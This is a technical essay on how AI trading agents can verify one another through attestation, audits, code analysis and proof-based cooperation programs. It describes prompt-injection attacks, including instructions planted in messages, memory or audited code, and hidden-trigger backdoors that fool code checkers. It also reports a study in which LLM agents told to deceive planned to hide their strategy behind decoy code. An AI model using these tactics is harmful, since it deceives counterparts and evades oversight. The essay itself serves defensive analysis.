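B's code can use TLS, the protocol behind secure web connections, to make sure it is talking to the right company. The server presents a certificate that ties its name to a cryptographic key, and the connection protects the reply from changes on the way. But the certificate doesn't identify the software running on the server. Mihalcea (2026), in *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation*, a working draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, points out that a compromised server can still present a valid certificate.

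A credential for an individual running service has a similar limit. It "authenticates the container and not the content" (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026, *AI Identity*). A model name in the reply is just more text from the provider.

A provider can save money by advertising one model and secretly running a cheaper one, such as a smaller model or a quantized version of the advertised one, with its weights rounded to fewer bits. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) studies whether a customer could detect the switch by sending queries and reading the replies, without being able to inspect the provider's machines.

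The revised version of *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* calls software-only methods of checking which model a provider runs "fundamentally unreliable". Statistical tests on the text of the replies need many queries and miss subtle substitutions. Tests that use the probabilities a model assigns to its words fail because those probabilities vary from run to run even when the provider is honest. Cai and colleagues also evaluated trusted hardware as a way to prove which model is running.

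More recent work gives the auditor better odds, at least against a provider that makes little effort to hide a substitution. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that asks a model to make simple choices, such as picking a number at random from a set. Different models favor different answers, so the answer frequencies form a fingerprint. The test compares the service's frequencies with those of a trusted endpoint on five such questions, using 250 requests in all. It had high detection rates across 240 pairings of an advertised model with a substitute, and an audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 US cents for the four models priced.

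Mixing makes this harder. If the provider uses the substitute for a fraction π of requests, the frequencies that the auditor sees are

$$P_{\text{service}} = (1-\pi)\,P_{\text{advertised}} + \pi\,P_{\text{substitute}}$$

so they differ from the advertised model's by only π times the full difference. The number of requests needed to detect a difference grows roughly with the inverse square of its size. At π = 0.2 the auditor needs about 25 times as many requests, or some 6,250 instead of 250. At the prices above that is still little more than a dollar, so a constant rate of mixing raises the cost of an audit without putting it out of reach.

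A provider that recognizes the test is a bigger problem. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that a provider could inspect prompts and send suspected test questions to the real model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* describes a method that avoids recognizable query patterns. It ranks the service's reply among replies from an authentic copy of the model that the auditor runs. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely. But the auditor needs such a copy, which outsiders cannot get for a proprietary model.

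Field evidence supports this suspicion. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 unofficial resellers of model access used in 187 academic papers, and tested 24 endpoints at three of them. Eleven endpoints failed the fingerprint check, and three more deviated substantially from the official model. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini-2.5-flash scored 84 percent through the official service and about 37 percent through the resellers. Fingerprints are probabilistic, so a match with another model is evidence of substitution but not proof. Zhang and colleagues excluded services that disclose where they send requests, naming OpenRouter as an example, so their failure rate isn't an estimate for the service behind TEE_HEE.

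These audits all measure what a provider does over many requests, but A needs to know what it does on one. Audits can catch a provider that swaps models to save money, because it will do so often. But a provider working with B's operator could run the right model in every audit and change only the reply that decides the trade, and no number of earlier queries would reveal that. Running the model inside the measured program, as Omega does in Step 1, prevents this. If that costs too much, the provider can attest its model, and B's code can check the attestation before sending the prompt. In the redesigned B, a false reply could at worst cancel the trade or lead B to accept a partner it should have refused.

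### Restarts from an old saved state

To survive a restart, an agent has to save its state, usually to a disk the operator controls. Encryption prevents the operator from reading or editing the saved file, but the operator can still keep old copies and give one back to the agent. An old copy passes every check for tampering because it is exactly what the agent wrote.

Suppose B's loss limit is 10 and its loss count resets to zero each month. On the last day of September, B saves file number 41, which records 12 losses. On October 1, it saves file number 42, which records none. If the operator then restarts B from file 41, B reads 12 losses and defects on A, even though the hash is valid and nobody has altered any data.

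The usual defense is a counter like Omega's, kept in trusted hardware or on independent machines so that the operator cannot lower it. B raises the counter whenever it saves and writes the new number into the file. At start-up, B compares the two numbers and refuses to run if they differ, for example if the file has 41 and the counter has 42. The designer also has to plan for crashes. If the machine fails after B raises the counter but before it finishes saving, B will reject the last file it saved, even though nobody has tampered with it.

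Restarts can also undo a signed reading. Suppose B tells A that it is ready, and the operator then restarts B from a moment before the checks. In the second run the credit service is down, so B cancels. A relies on the first statement, sends its file, and gets −1. To prevent this, B should save its promise and raise the counter before it signs, and after a restart it should honor any promise it finds.

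The operator could also use restarts to try for a better answer. Suppose the hosted model in the original version of B answers D one time in ten (Step 5 discusses why replies vary). An operator who restarts B from the same file up to ten times, stopping at the first D and passing on only that run's output, gets a defection with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. The operator could also run the copies at the same time. Otsuka and colleagues note that without some tie to particular hardware, nobody can ensure that only one instance of an agent is running.

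Outside data can be stale in the same way. The signature on yesterday's price is still valid today, so B's code has to check the date, or send a fresh nonce with its request and require it in the signed reply. For the agent's own state, Mihalcea asks for new evidence just before any high-impact action such as a payment, tied to the connection in use so that nobody can substitute another machine's evidence. According to the draft, some gap between the check and the action will always remain.

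### Instructions hidden in inputs

For ordinary code, A can list the values that change a decision, such as a count above 10 or a reply other than "ok". A can't make such a list for a language model, because the model receives its standing instructions and the material it is supposed to judge as one stream of text, and it may follow an instruction in that material. Forough and colleagues count this among the differences between agents and conventional software, whose developers fix the logic in advance and keep it separate from the data. They cite EchoLeak, a 2025 exploit in which a single malicious email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak sensitive data without the user doing anything.

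In the trade, several parties might try this. A could hide a line in its message that tells B's model to answer C, then send junk and collect 3. B's operator could plant the opposite instruction in a document that B looks up before trading, which would leave the hash unchanged and let the operator blame someone else. A competitor of both firms might do it to spoil the trade. Hu and colleagues point out that attackers can also inject text into an agent's memory, so the instruction can arrive long before it takes effect.

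Attesting the model doesn't help here, because the right model with the right weights can still follow a planted instruction. Restricting the model's output doesn't help either, because even if B's code accepts only a single letter, C or D, an attacker might want either one.

The restriction has to apply to the input. If A's message can contain only the file's size, its hash and a trade number, the message has no room for an instruction. Where the model must read free text, the measured code can at least confine its influence to whether a trade happens, as in the redesigned B.

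### Receipts after the move and forecasts before it

Trusted hardware can also sign a receipt, which is a record of what a program did that covers a hash of the program, the input and the output. Nous Research suggested a version of this for TEE_HEE in which the agent could sign each message with a key that only it holds, and readers could ignore unsigned messages. Phala also lists such signed messages among the uses of attestation. A reader would then know that a post came from the agent and not from its developer, but the signature would still be valid if OpenRouter had changed the wording before the agent signed it.

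In a simultaneous trade, A gets the receipt only after it has chosen, so the receipt can't help A predict what B will do in that trade. If it later shows that B sent junk because the credit service was down, A learns why it got −1, but its payoff doesn't change. B's signed statement of readiness is useful before the trade only because the measured code leaves B no way to do anything else after signing. If B's program could still change course, A would learn very little from the statement.

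Receipts do help when the firms expect to trade again. Suppose that after each trade there is a probability δ of another, and that A cooperates until it finds that B has cheated, after which both defect forever. If A can't recognize junk at once and finds out only after n trades, B's firm can collect 3 in each of those trades and nothing later. Honest trading earns it 2 every time. Honesty is at least as good if

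$$\frac{2}{1-\delta} \;\ge\; \frac{3\,(1-\delta^{n})}{1-\delta}, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad \delta^{n} \ge \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

When A needs five trades to discover the fraud, δ has to be at least 0.80. If a receipt shows after every trade whether B's program sent the real file, n falls to 1 and δ = 0.33 is enough. Receipts also reach firms outside the trade, which would otherwise have only A's and B's conflicting accounts. If the receipts record the inputs, they also help A distinguish a partner that cheats from one whose credit service is unreliable, and the second partner may be worth another chance.

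Receipts can also support a settlement after a single trade. Suppose each firm leaves a deposit with a third party and gets it back only by presenting a receipt that shows its program sent the real file. Defecting gains a firm 1 whatever the other side does, so any deposit larger than 1 makes cooperation the better choice. The deposit changes the payoffs, so the firms are no longer playing the original Prisoner's Dilemma.

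The settlement rules must count a missing receipt as a defection, or an operator whose agent cheated would withhold the receipt. The receipt must include the trade number, so that nobody can present an old one, and the program must check the file against a hash that the firms agreed on beforehand. The operator could still drop the file after the program sends it, so the third party should be able to demand a second copy before it returns the deposit.

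## Step 3: try to establish from the source code what the program will do

A now has B's source code, a hash that ties it to the program B's machine loaded, and a list of the outside values that can change the action. A must still work out what the code does with those values. Reading the code is enough for the short programs shown so far. But no method works for every program that B's designer could submit, and a designer who wants to cheat can look for a program that A's method gets wrong.

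### Rice's theorem

The American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published the relevant theorem in 1953. It concerns methods for deciding whether a program has some property, under four conditions:

- The method must handle every program in a general-purpose language, with no limit on running time or memory.
- The property depends only on behavior. If two programs give the same outputs for the same inputs, and run forever on the same inputs, then both have the property or neither does.
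- At least one program has the property and at least one lacks it.
- The method always halts, and its answer is always a correct yes or no.

Rice proved that no general method can decide, for every program, whether it has a given behavioral property that some programs have and others lack. "Cooperates with A" is such a property. A can still check whether a program has fewer than 100 lines by counting them, because that depends only on the program's text.

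The proof for cooperation is short. Take any program M that needs no input, and build this bot around it:

```
def B_M(hash_A):
    simulate(M)      # ignore whatever M outputs
    return C
```

If M halts, the bot reaches its last line and cooperates. If M runs forever, the bot never sends its file, which is as bad for A as receiving junk. So the bot cooperates exactly when M halts. If A had a method for deciding whether any given program cooperates, it could apply the method to this bot and learn whether M halts.

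Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no method can decide this for every M. Suppose a function called halts could. Someone could then write a program that reconstructs its own source by quining and passes it to halts. The program loops forever if the answer is "halts" and stops if the answer is "runs forever", so either answer is wrong.

Rice's general proof uses the same trick. Suppose a program that runs forever on every input lacks the property, and pick any program G that has it. A program that first simulates M and then behaves like G has the property exactly when M halts. If the program that runs forever has the property, the same argument works for the property's negation.

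### What A can still prove

Rice's theorem rules out one method for all programs, but A needs a verdict on only one program, and the hash has already fixed its text. Many programs are easy to judge. Step 2 ended with a version of B that runs all its checks first and can then only send the real file:

```
def B(hash_A, message):
    if not checks_pass(hash_A, message):
        return CANCEL
    sign("ready")
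    send(real_file)
    return C
```

Even if the checks call a language model whose output nobody can predict, A can still prove that B cooperates once it has signed, because the lines after the signature contain no way to defect. The proof holds only if the checks cannot change what those later lines do. In Python, code inside the checks could replace the send function with one that sends junk, so A must also rule that out. A can skip this step in a language that forbids such replacements.

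A checker program can do the same work automatically if it may answer "unknown". Programmers call a checker sound if it never approves a program that lacks the property. A simple sound checker could ignore all conditions, follow every path through the code, and approve B only if no path ends in defection. It always finishes, because the code has finitely many lines, but it will answer "unknown" for some harmless programs, such as this one:

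```
def B(n):
    if (n*n + n) % 2 == 1:  return D
    return C
```

The program never defects for any whole number n, because n² + n = n(n + 1), and either n or n + 1 is always even. A checker that tracks whether numbers are odd or even could prove this and would approve the program. Rice's theorem implies that every sound checker that always halts fails to approve some programs that never defect. But B's designer can see which programs A's checker accepts, and can usually delete or rewrite a line that the checker can't analyze. The checker's limits mostly affect honest designers with complicated programs, who must simplify them or lose the trade.

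Restricting the language can remove the blind spots altogether. Tennenholtz's language has no loops, so every program in it halts. If the inputs also have a fixed maximum length, A can in principle settle any question about a program's outputs by trying every input. This remains true if the language allows loops with a fixed number of repetitions.

Technically, every real computer is a restricted machine too, because its memory is finite. A deterministic program that returns to an earlier state of the whole machine will repeat itself forever, so A could determine whether B halts by running it until it either halted or repeated a state. But one gigabyte of memory has about 2 to the power of 8 billion possible states, so A can't count on getting an answer in any practical amount of time.

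### Deadlines

Because real agents have deadlines, the halting problem might seem irrelevant. If the trade closes after one second, a program that is still running has failed to cooperate, whether or not it would have halted later.

This objection is correct for one run on known inputs. If B is deterministic and has recorded its inputs, as recommended in Step 2, A can run B's program on those inputs up to the deadline and see what it returns.

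A can't count on a shortcut, though. Suppose A had a predictor that needed at most half the deadline for any program. B could run that predictor on its own source and then do the opposite of the prediction, all within the deadline, and the predictor would be wrong about B. In the worst case, A needs about as much computing time as B. (Step 4 deals with what happens when B's program is also trying to predict A.)

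Claims about all inputs are much harder to settle. A needs such a claim if some value will arrive only after A has committed itself, and an auditor needs one to certify B once for every future partner. A time limit on each run doesn't help if messages can have any length:

```
def B(message):
    simulate M for len(message) steps
    if M has halted:  return D
    return C
```

Every run of this program ends promptly, but it cooperates on all messages if and only if M never halts. Deciding whether it always cooperates is therefore the halting problem again.

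If message length is limited, the question is decidable because A can try every possible message. At a billion runs per second, this takes about 4 seconds for 32-bit messages and about 585 years for 64-bit messages.

A theorem that Stephen Cook published in 1971 suggests that no method is much faster in every case. It concerns satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Any formula can be turned into a bot that defects when the formula is true. Here is one that reads three bits of A's message:

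```
def B(x, y, z):
    if (x or y) and (not x or z) and (not y or not z):
        return D
    return C
```

Two of the eight possible messages, 010 and 101, make the bot defect. In general, a bot like this defects on some message exactly when its formula has a solution.

Cook showed that satisfiability is NP-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems whose solutions are quick to check. Deciding whether a time-limited program can ever defect, on messages up to a given length, is therefore NP-complete too. The opposite question, whether it always cooperates, is coNP-complete. Both results count the time limit as part of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe that no method can solve every case of either question in time that grows only polynomially with its size, but nobody has proved this.

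That describes the worst case. Automatic solvers often settle formulas with many thousands of variables when the formulas come from ordinary hardware and software, so A should try one before giving up. A designer can write a harder formula to defeat the solver, but A can then treat a timeout as a reason to refuse.

### Whom to trust for the link from code to behavior

Haldar, Chandra and Franz (2004) objected in *Semantic Remote Attestation* that anyone who infers a program's behavior from its hash is trusting the program's vendor. The remedies proposed since then differ mainly in whom A has to trust instead.

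A's most direct remedy is to read the code. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes a protected relay for traffic to language models whose program is small enough for a user, or the user's coding agent, to audit. The user then rebuilds the program and accepts only the matching hash. In the paper's words, this kind of audit "rests on review rather than proof", so A has to trust its own reading. The audit makes a malicious author's job harder but doesn't rule such an author out.

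**Proofs shipped with the code.** Checking a proof is mechanical, even though finding one can take ingenuity. In proof-carrying code, a technique from the 1990s, B's designer finds the proof and sends it with the program, and A runs a small proof checker. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because nobody has to find proofs for all programs, and A doesn't trade if B's designer can't supply one.

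A then doesn't need to trust B's firm, only the proof checker, the checker's model of how the programming language works, and the statement that the designer proved. A should read that statement carefully. "B returns C" is too weak if B can return C after sending junk, so A should ask for a proof that the file B sends has the hash that the firms agreed on.

Sadeghi and Stüble (2004), in *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms*, saw proof-carrying code as a long-term hope, because even the companies demanding a property could not state it formally. They were considering whole personal computers, with an operating system and many applications. The statement A needs is much shorter, so proofs look more practical for a small trading program than they did for those machines.

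**Semantic attestation.** Haldar and colleagues run the program on a trusted virtual machine, meaning a language runtime such as the one that executes Java programs. A sends the virtual machine a check to perform. The virtual machine either analyzes the program's code or monitors the program as it runs, then reports the result to A. A verifies the virtual machine itself with the standard hash-based procedure.

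Haldar and colleagues' first prototype watched a file-sharing program's outgoing messages to check that the program gave its own network address and offered only files it had. Sending 5,000 messages and receiving the replies took between 9.5 and 10.2 seconds with or without the checks. Their second prototype tested whether volunteers' computers were fast and accurate enough to help search for large prime numbers. They had no trusted hardware for either prototype, so their chain of signatures started at the operating system.

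Watching a program run avoids having to predict what it will do, but that may not be enough in the trade between A and B. Suppose the virtual machine checks B's outgoing file against the agreed hash and blocks junk. If A has already sent its own file, A still gets −1, because a blocked file is worth no more to A than junk. The virtual machine has to send the real file itself, whatever B's program does, as the wrapper in Step 1 does.

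A has to trust the virtual machine, its standard libraries and the operating system below. A also has to choose a check that captures what it wants. In *Semantic Remote Attestation*, a blog post named after the paper, Bechtold objected that it was unclear whether such a virtual machine could supply every property a remote party might need, and that the method worked only for Java and similar languages, whose compiled code keeps enough structure to analyze.

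**Property-based attestation.** Sadeghi and Stüble wanted a machine to be able to prove that it has a property without revealing its configuration. They worried, among other things, that content providers could otherwise refuse to deal with anyone who ran Linux. In their scheme, an outside evaluator examines a configuration and signs a certificate stating that the configuration has a given property. In one version, the trusted hardware on B's machine compares the certificate with the configuration it has measured and reports to A only that the property holds.

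This could ease the problem of frequent updates described in Step 1, since A could keep accepting the same property while B's hash changed. But the evaluator has to certify each new version and revoke the certificate of any old version in which someone finds a bug.

A now has to take the evaluator's word that the code has the certified property. Sadeghi and Stüble say that both sides must trust the evaluator fully. They used an evaluator because they thought it "difficult, if not impossible" in practice for a machine to determine such properties. Niemi, Sovio and Ekberg add in their survey, *Towards Interoperable Enclave Attestation*, that even when a property has been certified, it can be hard to say how it helps predict the program's behavior. A certificate that the program "meets industry security standards" would be almost useless to A, which needs a certificate that the program "sends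 the agreed file after signing".

**An attested auditor.** A program can take the evaluator's place. Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, describes a way to audit secret source code inside trusted hardware and bind the verdict to the code's hash. It uses two published programs, a builder and an auditor:

1. The builder compiles B's source inside trusted hardware. It signs a statement that source with hash h produces a program with measurement m.
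2. The auditor runs public tools on the source. It signs a statement that source with hash h, under these audit settings, received this verdict.
3. B attests in the usual way, and A sees the measurement m.
4. A checks that the builder's statement contains the same m, and that both statements contain the same h and the same build settings. It also works out the hashes of the builder and the auditor from their public releases.

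A then knows that B is running a program whose source received that verdict, though A has never seen the source. A doesn't have to trust the developer but does have to trust the compiler and the audit tools, since a malicious compiler could add code that makes the program defect, and no audit of the source would find it.

What the verdict establishes depends on the tool. Imamura built a prototype that runs Bandit, a scanner for common security flaws, on Python code. A clean result from Bandit would give A almost no information about cooperation, because "return D" is not a security flaw. A fuzzer, which runs a program on many generated inputs, can report only that it detected no failure, while a proof checker can establish a theorem. The design lets B's firm give the auditor a private proof, so B could have the certainty of proof-carrying code while keeping both the program and the proof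 secret.

Imamura warns that a developer can run many audits and show only the favorable ones, and advises the other side to specify the audit settings it requires. That may not be enough if the auditor's answers vary randomly between runs. If a language-model auditor wrongly passes a hostile program one time in ten, a developer who runs the same audit 20 times gets at least one pass with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 percent. A should also insist on a fixed random seed or a record of every attempt.

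*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes an auditor of this sort. A language-model agent inside trusted hardware reads private files and answers an outsider's questions with true, false, unsure or error. The prototype checked 21 published computer science projects for five broad properties, such as whether the code implemented the system described in the project's paper. A could ask such an auditor questions that are awkward to express in formal logic, such as whether B treats first-time partners differently.

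A would be trusting the model's judgment, which B's firm can influence. The firm can plant instructions to the model in the code. Rowstron considers it infeasible to keep these out, since the auditor has to read the files, so the system only records what the auditor read. That record might help in court afterwards, but not at the moment of the trade. In the prototype, the audited party also supplies the access key for whichever outside model it prefers, but A should be the one to choose the model.

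| Remedy | What links the code to the property | What A has to trust for that link |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the source | A's own review | A's reading |
| Proof shipped with the code | A formal proof | The proof checker, its model of the language, and the statement proved |
| Semantic attestation | Analysis or monitoring on B's machine | The virtual machine and the software below it, and the check that A chose |
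| Property-based attestation | A signed certificate | The evaluator |
| Attested auditor with fixed tools | The tools' verdict | The tools and the compiler |
| Attested auditor with a language model | The model's answers | The model, and its provider if the model runs elsewhere |

Niemi and colleagues noted that practical implementations of semantic attestation were still not widely available. For a program as small as the redesigned B, a shipped proof requires the least trust. If the firm wants to keep its code secret, it can send the proof through an attested auditor.

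### Language models as readers of code

Most programs come with no proof, so A may well ask a language model to read them. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) measured how well that works. Its benchmark, SPARC, contains 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public library. They average 76 lines, and 85 use randomness. A model reads a program's source code and predicts whether the program will cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers ran the programs to get the correct answers.

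The models were also given two altered versions of the code, to make sure that they were reading the logic. The "masked" version has no comments and has meaningless class names, and the "obfuscated" version has nearly all the names scrambled. The figures for GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 come from prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning. The other two models reason by default.

| Model | Original | Masked | Obfuscated |
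|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |

The models clearly used more than names. Step-by-step reasoning mattered much more than names did, raising Mistral Small, a weaker model, from 40.2 to 79.7 percent on the original programs. Still, the best model misjudged about 29 of the 239 masked programs and about 38 of the obfuscated ones. These models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models are better at programming and would probably score higher.

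The models did significantly worse on programs that use randomness. Part of the reason may be that some questions about these programs can't be answered reliably. A program that defects with probability 5 percent in each round has a 60 percent chance of never defecting in ten rounds, so even a perfect reader of the code would often be wrong about a particular run.

For the deterministic programs, A wouldn't need a prediction. It could run the program for ten rounds against the same opponent, as Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner did to get their answers. Reading the source code is useful when a single run doesn't settle the question, as with a claim about every message and every price. SPARC doesn't test such claims.

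### What agents told to deceive wrote

In the accompanying games, language models wrote the programs too. Agents based on the model Kimi K2 played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players on a small grid collect colored coins. Any coin earns the collector 1 point, but if it is the opponent's color, the opponent loses 2. Each agent wrote a new program for each of ten stages, after seeing the opponent's previous program and the results. The programs could also read each other's current source while they played.

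Some agents were told only to maximize their score, and others to do so cooperatively. Agents in a third group were allowed to mislead the opponent when that was to their advantage. These agents were reminded in their prompt that the opponent would see their code, and were told to build in any deception "without revealing it in the code".

In the Coin Game, one deceptive agent noticed that its opponent always headed for a coin by a fixed rule, so its program could predict the opponent's next step and choose the best reply. The agent privately planned to hide this look-ahead. The program would contain a decoy function that looked like a simple rule for chasing coins, the functions that performed the look-ahead would have bland names, and a comment would describe the whole program as a slightly improved version of the simple rule.

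The finished program is much less deceptive than the plan. It contains neither the decoy nor the misleading comment, and the loop that predicts the opponent's move is in plain view. Of the planned concealment, only a blandly named scoring function remains. A reader who traced the code would have understood it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner present this as a single interesting case, so it doesn't show how often such plans fail.

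Across the games, the deceptive agents made the most attempts to exploit opponents, and only they used feints (programs written mainly to mislead) with any frequency. They did not substantially outscore their opponents. But the researchers used another language model, GPT-4o, to identify the feints, and it could read the agents' private plans as well as their code, while A would have only the code.

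Deception didn't always die out either. In simulated populations where higher-scoring types spread, the plain score-maximizers took over in the Coin Game. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were each stable.

### Code written to mislead

The programs in SPARC come from a library for studying the game, and their authors had no reason to fool someone reading the code. Scrambling the names makes a program harder to read but leaves its logic as it was. A hostile designer can change the logic too, for example like this:

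```
def B(size, fee):
    total = size + fee
    if total - fee != size:  return D    # corrupted record
    return C
```

In exact arithmetic the condition can never be true, so the line looks like a harmless safety check. But computers round most decimal fractions. With a size of 0.5 and a fee of 0.25, B cooperates. With a size of 0.1 and a fee of 0.2, adding the fee and then subtracting it gives slightly more than 0.1, and B defects. If B's operator sets the fee, it can choose when B defects. A sound checker that models the computer's rounding would not approve this program, but one that assumes exact arithmetic would, so A has to trust a checker's model of the language as well as its logic.

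A designer can also make the trigger almost impossible to find. For example, B could be written to defect only when a hash of the message equals a particular value. Testing a billion random messages would almost certainly not find one that makes B defect, but an operator who knows the right message could arrange for B to receive it. A would see the suspicious line in the source code but couldn't work out which message triggers the defection.

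Programs that use simpler methods to read their opponent's code are easier to fool. In another experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had DeepSeek-V3 write programs that judged whether their opponent was similar to themselves. These programs cooperated in 85.5 percent of moves, though nobody had coordinated their texts. That is an improvement on CliqueBot, which doesn't cooperate if even one byte differs. But the suggested methods for judging similarity included counting how often the words for cooperation and defection appear in the opponent's code. A hostile program could pass that test by repeating the right word in lines that never run.

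Even if A's model reads source code very accurately, B's designer can probably use the same model to test hostile programs before submitting one. Suppose the model misjudges 12 percent of hostile programs, and its mistakes are independent. A designer who writes 36 hostile drafts then has a 99 percent chance that at least one gets past it, since 1 − 0.88³⁶ ≈ 0.99. The designer submits that draft, so A faces a program that the model misjudges, even though it judges 88 percent of hostile programs correctly.

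A can still use a language model to look for inputs that make B defect, since A can check any it finds with a single run. If the model finds none, A has no such test for that result, so A should ask for a proof before sending the file.

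## Step 4: work out what happens when each program reasons about the other

So far A has studied B as a fixed program, but B's designer also needs to predict how A will play. Even against the redesigned B of Step 2, A does best to send junk unless B's checks cover A. B therefore has to check that A will cooperate, A has to check the same about B, and each check depends on the other's result.

CliqueBot avoids the problem by comparing texts, but it defects on any program that differs by even a byte. A program can instead try to predict its counterpart's action, either by searching for a proof about it or by running the counterpart's code.

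### DUPOC and CUPOD

Critch and colleagues study two programs that search for a proof before they act. DUPOC defects unless it finds a proof of cooperation, and CUPOD cooperates unless it finds a proof of defection:

```
def DUPOC(k, other):
    if proof_search(k, "other cooperates with me"):  return C
    return D

def CUPOD(k, other):
    if proof_search(k, "other defects against me"):  return D
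    return C
```

The number k is the proof budget, the maximum length of proof the program looks for. In the simplest version, the program goes through every string of up to k characters in alphabetical order and checks whether it is a valid proof. The proofs use a formal system that can describe any computer program, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. The search requires the other program's source code, not just its hash.

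The budget can decide the outcome. CUPOD with a budget of 10 characters cooperates with DefectBot and gets −1, because the proof that DefectBot defects takes more than 10 characters. With a budget of a billion, it finds the proof, defects, and gets 0.

If the formal system proves only true statements, DUPOC never gets −1, because it cooperates only after proving that the other program will cooperate. CUPOD likewise never gets 3, because it defects only after proving that the other program will defect. Both programs work despite Rice's theorem because each has a default action for when its search finds no proof.

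### Why two DUPOCs cooperate

Suppose A and B both run DUPOC with the same large k. Each copy cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other cooperates, so neither cooperates unconditionally.

Most people conclude that both searches end without finding a proof, so both programs defect. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty over several talks, giving them five minutes to discuss the question in small groups, and about 95 percent expected defection. The most common reason was that the proof would have to show that A proves that B proves that A proves, and so on without end. In his earlier paper, Critch reports that he and all of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he had seen face the question got it wrong at first.

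In fact both programs cooperate once k is large enough. The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. If a formal system can prove "if X is provable, then X is true" for some statement X, then it can prove X. Löb's theorem puts no limit on the length of the proofs, so Critch proved a version with a limit. Let p(k) be a statement about the number k. Suppose the system can prove, for all k above some threshold, that

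$$\Box_k\,p(k) \rightarrow p(k),$$

where the box means "has a proof of at most k symbols". Then, for all k above some possibly higher threshold, p(k) really does have a proof of at most k symbols.

For two DUPOCs, let p(k) be "DUPOC with budget k cooperates with its copy". The condition holds because, if a proof of p(k) exists within the budget, the search finds it and the program returns C. The formal system can prove this implication from the code without settling whether such a proof exists.

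The proof of the theorem then runs roughly as follows.

1. Construct a sentence Ψ that is equivalent to "if Ψ has a proof of at most n symbols, then the DUPOCs cooperate". Here n grows with k but stays much smaller than k. The self-reference works much like quining.
2. Suppose Ψ has a proof of at most n symbols. The system can then prove Ψ. It can also prove that Ψ has such a proof, because checking a proof is a mechanical computation that the system can reproduce. Together, these two facts give a proof that the DUPOCs cooperate. That proof is longer than n symbols, but it fits within k if k is large enough.
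3. If a proof of cooperation fits within k, the DUPOCs find it and cooperate. So if Ψ has a proof of at most n symbols, the DUPOCs cooperate. But that is exactly what Ψ asserts, so steps 1 to 3 amount to a proof of Ψ.
4. This proof hardly gets longer as k grows, because k enters it only through its digits. For large k, it is shorter than n.
5. Ψ therefore has a proof of at most n symbols. By step 2, a proof of cooperation fits within k, and both searches find it.

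This argument doesn't assume that either program cooperates. The same argument can't show that two DUPOCs defect, because DUPOC's code has no line that makes it defect when it finds a proof of defection.

### How large the budget has to be

The theorem guarantees that a threshold exists but does not give its value. In step 2 of the argument, the system must reproduce the checking of its own proofs, and the threshold depends on how much work that takes. Critch and colleagues assumed that the work grows in proportion to the length of the proof being checked. Duclaux and colleagues built a specific formal system and proved that the work grows no faster than the 16th power of the length.

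That is enough for the theorem, but it guarantees little at practical sizes. Suppose the argument requires checking a proof of log₂ k symbols, and that the check uses an amount of the budget equal to the 16th power of that length. The check then fits within the budget only once k passes about 3 × 10³². The 16th power is an upper limit, and the check may use far less.

Searching in alphabetical order is also hopeless. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10³⁴ strings of 20 characters, and checking them all at a billion per second would take about 3 × 10¹⁷ years. Duclaux and colleagues therefore proved how their programs behave instead of running them.

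Critch and colleagues point out that the order of the search doesn't matter to the theorem. If the designers put the right proof first in the search order, both programs will find it in a fraction of a second. B's designer could send that proof along with the program, as with the proof-carrying code of Step 3. The proof's details depend on how each firm wrote its program, so the designer would have to adapt it to each counterpart or family of similar counterparts.

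### What each program earns

The same theorem, with "defects" in place of "cooperates", shows that two CUPODs defect on each other once k is large. These are the payoffs to the designer who picks the row, with equal and large budgets:

| | against DUPOC | against CUPOD | against DefectBot | against CooperateBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUPOC | 2 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| CUPOD | −1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

CUPOD does no better than DUPOC in any column, although it looks more generous. Before two CUPODs exchange source code, neither can prove anything about the other, so both cooperate and get 2. After the exchange, each finds a proof that the other will defect, so both defect and get 0. Critch and colleagues conclude that companies and other institutions should consider adopting DUPOC-like policies before they reveal their inner workings.

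Two DUPOCs are a program equilibrium, because no program can earn more than 2 against DUPOC. They also don't need identical source code. Critch's 2016 theorem covers any two programs that cooperate whenever they find a proof that the other will cooperate, provided their budgets are large enough and allow for the length of the other's source code. One can differ from the other by an extra comment, its budget or its programming language. The average payoff in the first section's market with ten builds of CliqueBot was 0.2, and it would be 2 if those were ten builds of DUPOC with large budgets.

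Randomness does limited harm too. Critch and colleagues describe a version of DUPOC that cooperates with probability q if it can prove that the other program cooperates with probability at least q. If two copies make their random draws independently, both cooperate with probability q². At q = 0.95, both cooperate in about 90 percent of trades, and each side averages 1.90. In just under 5 percent of trades, A sends its file and gets junk.

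DUPOC cooperates only when it can verify within its budget that the other program will cooperate. A program that always cooperates still gets −1 if its code is too tangled to analyze. DUPOC also defects against any program with a hidden bit like the one in Step 1. The published code returns D for one setting of the bit, so nobody can prove from the code that the program will cooperate.

### DUPOC against CUPOD

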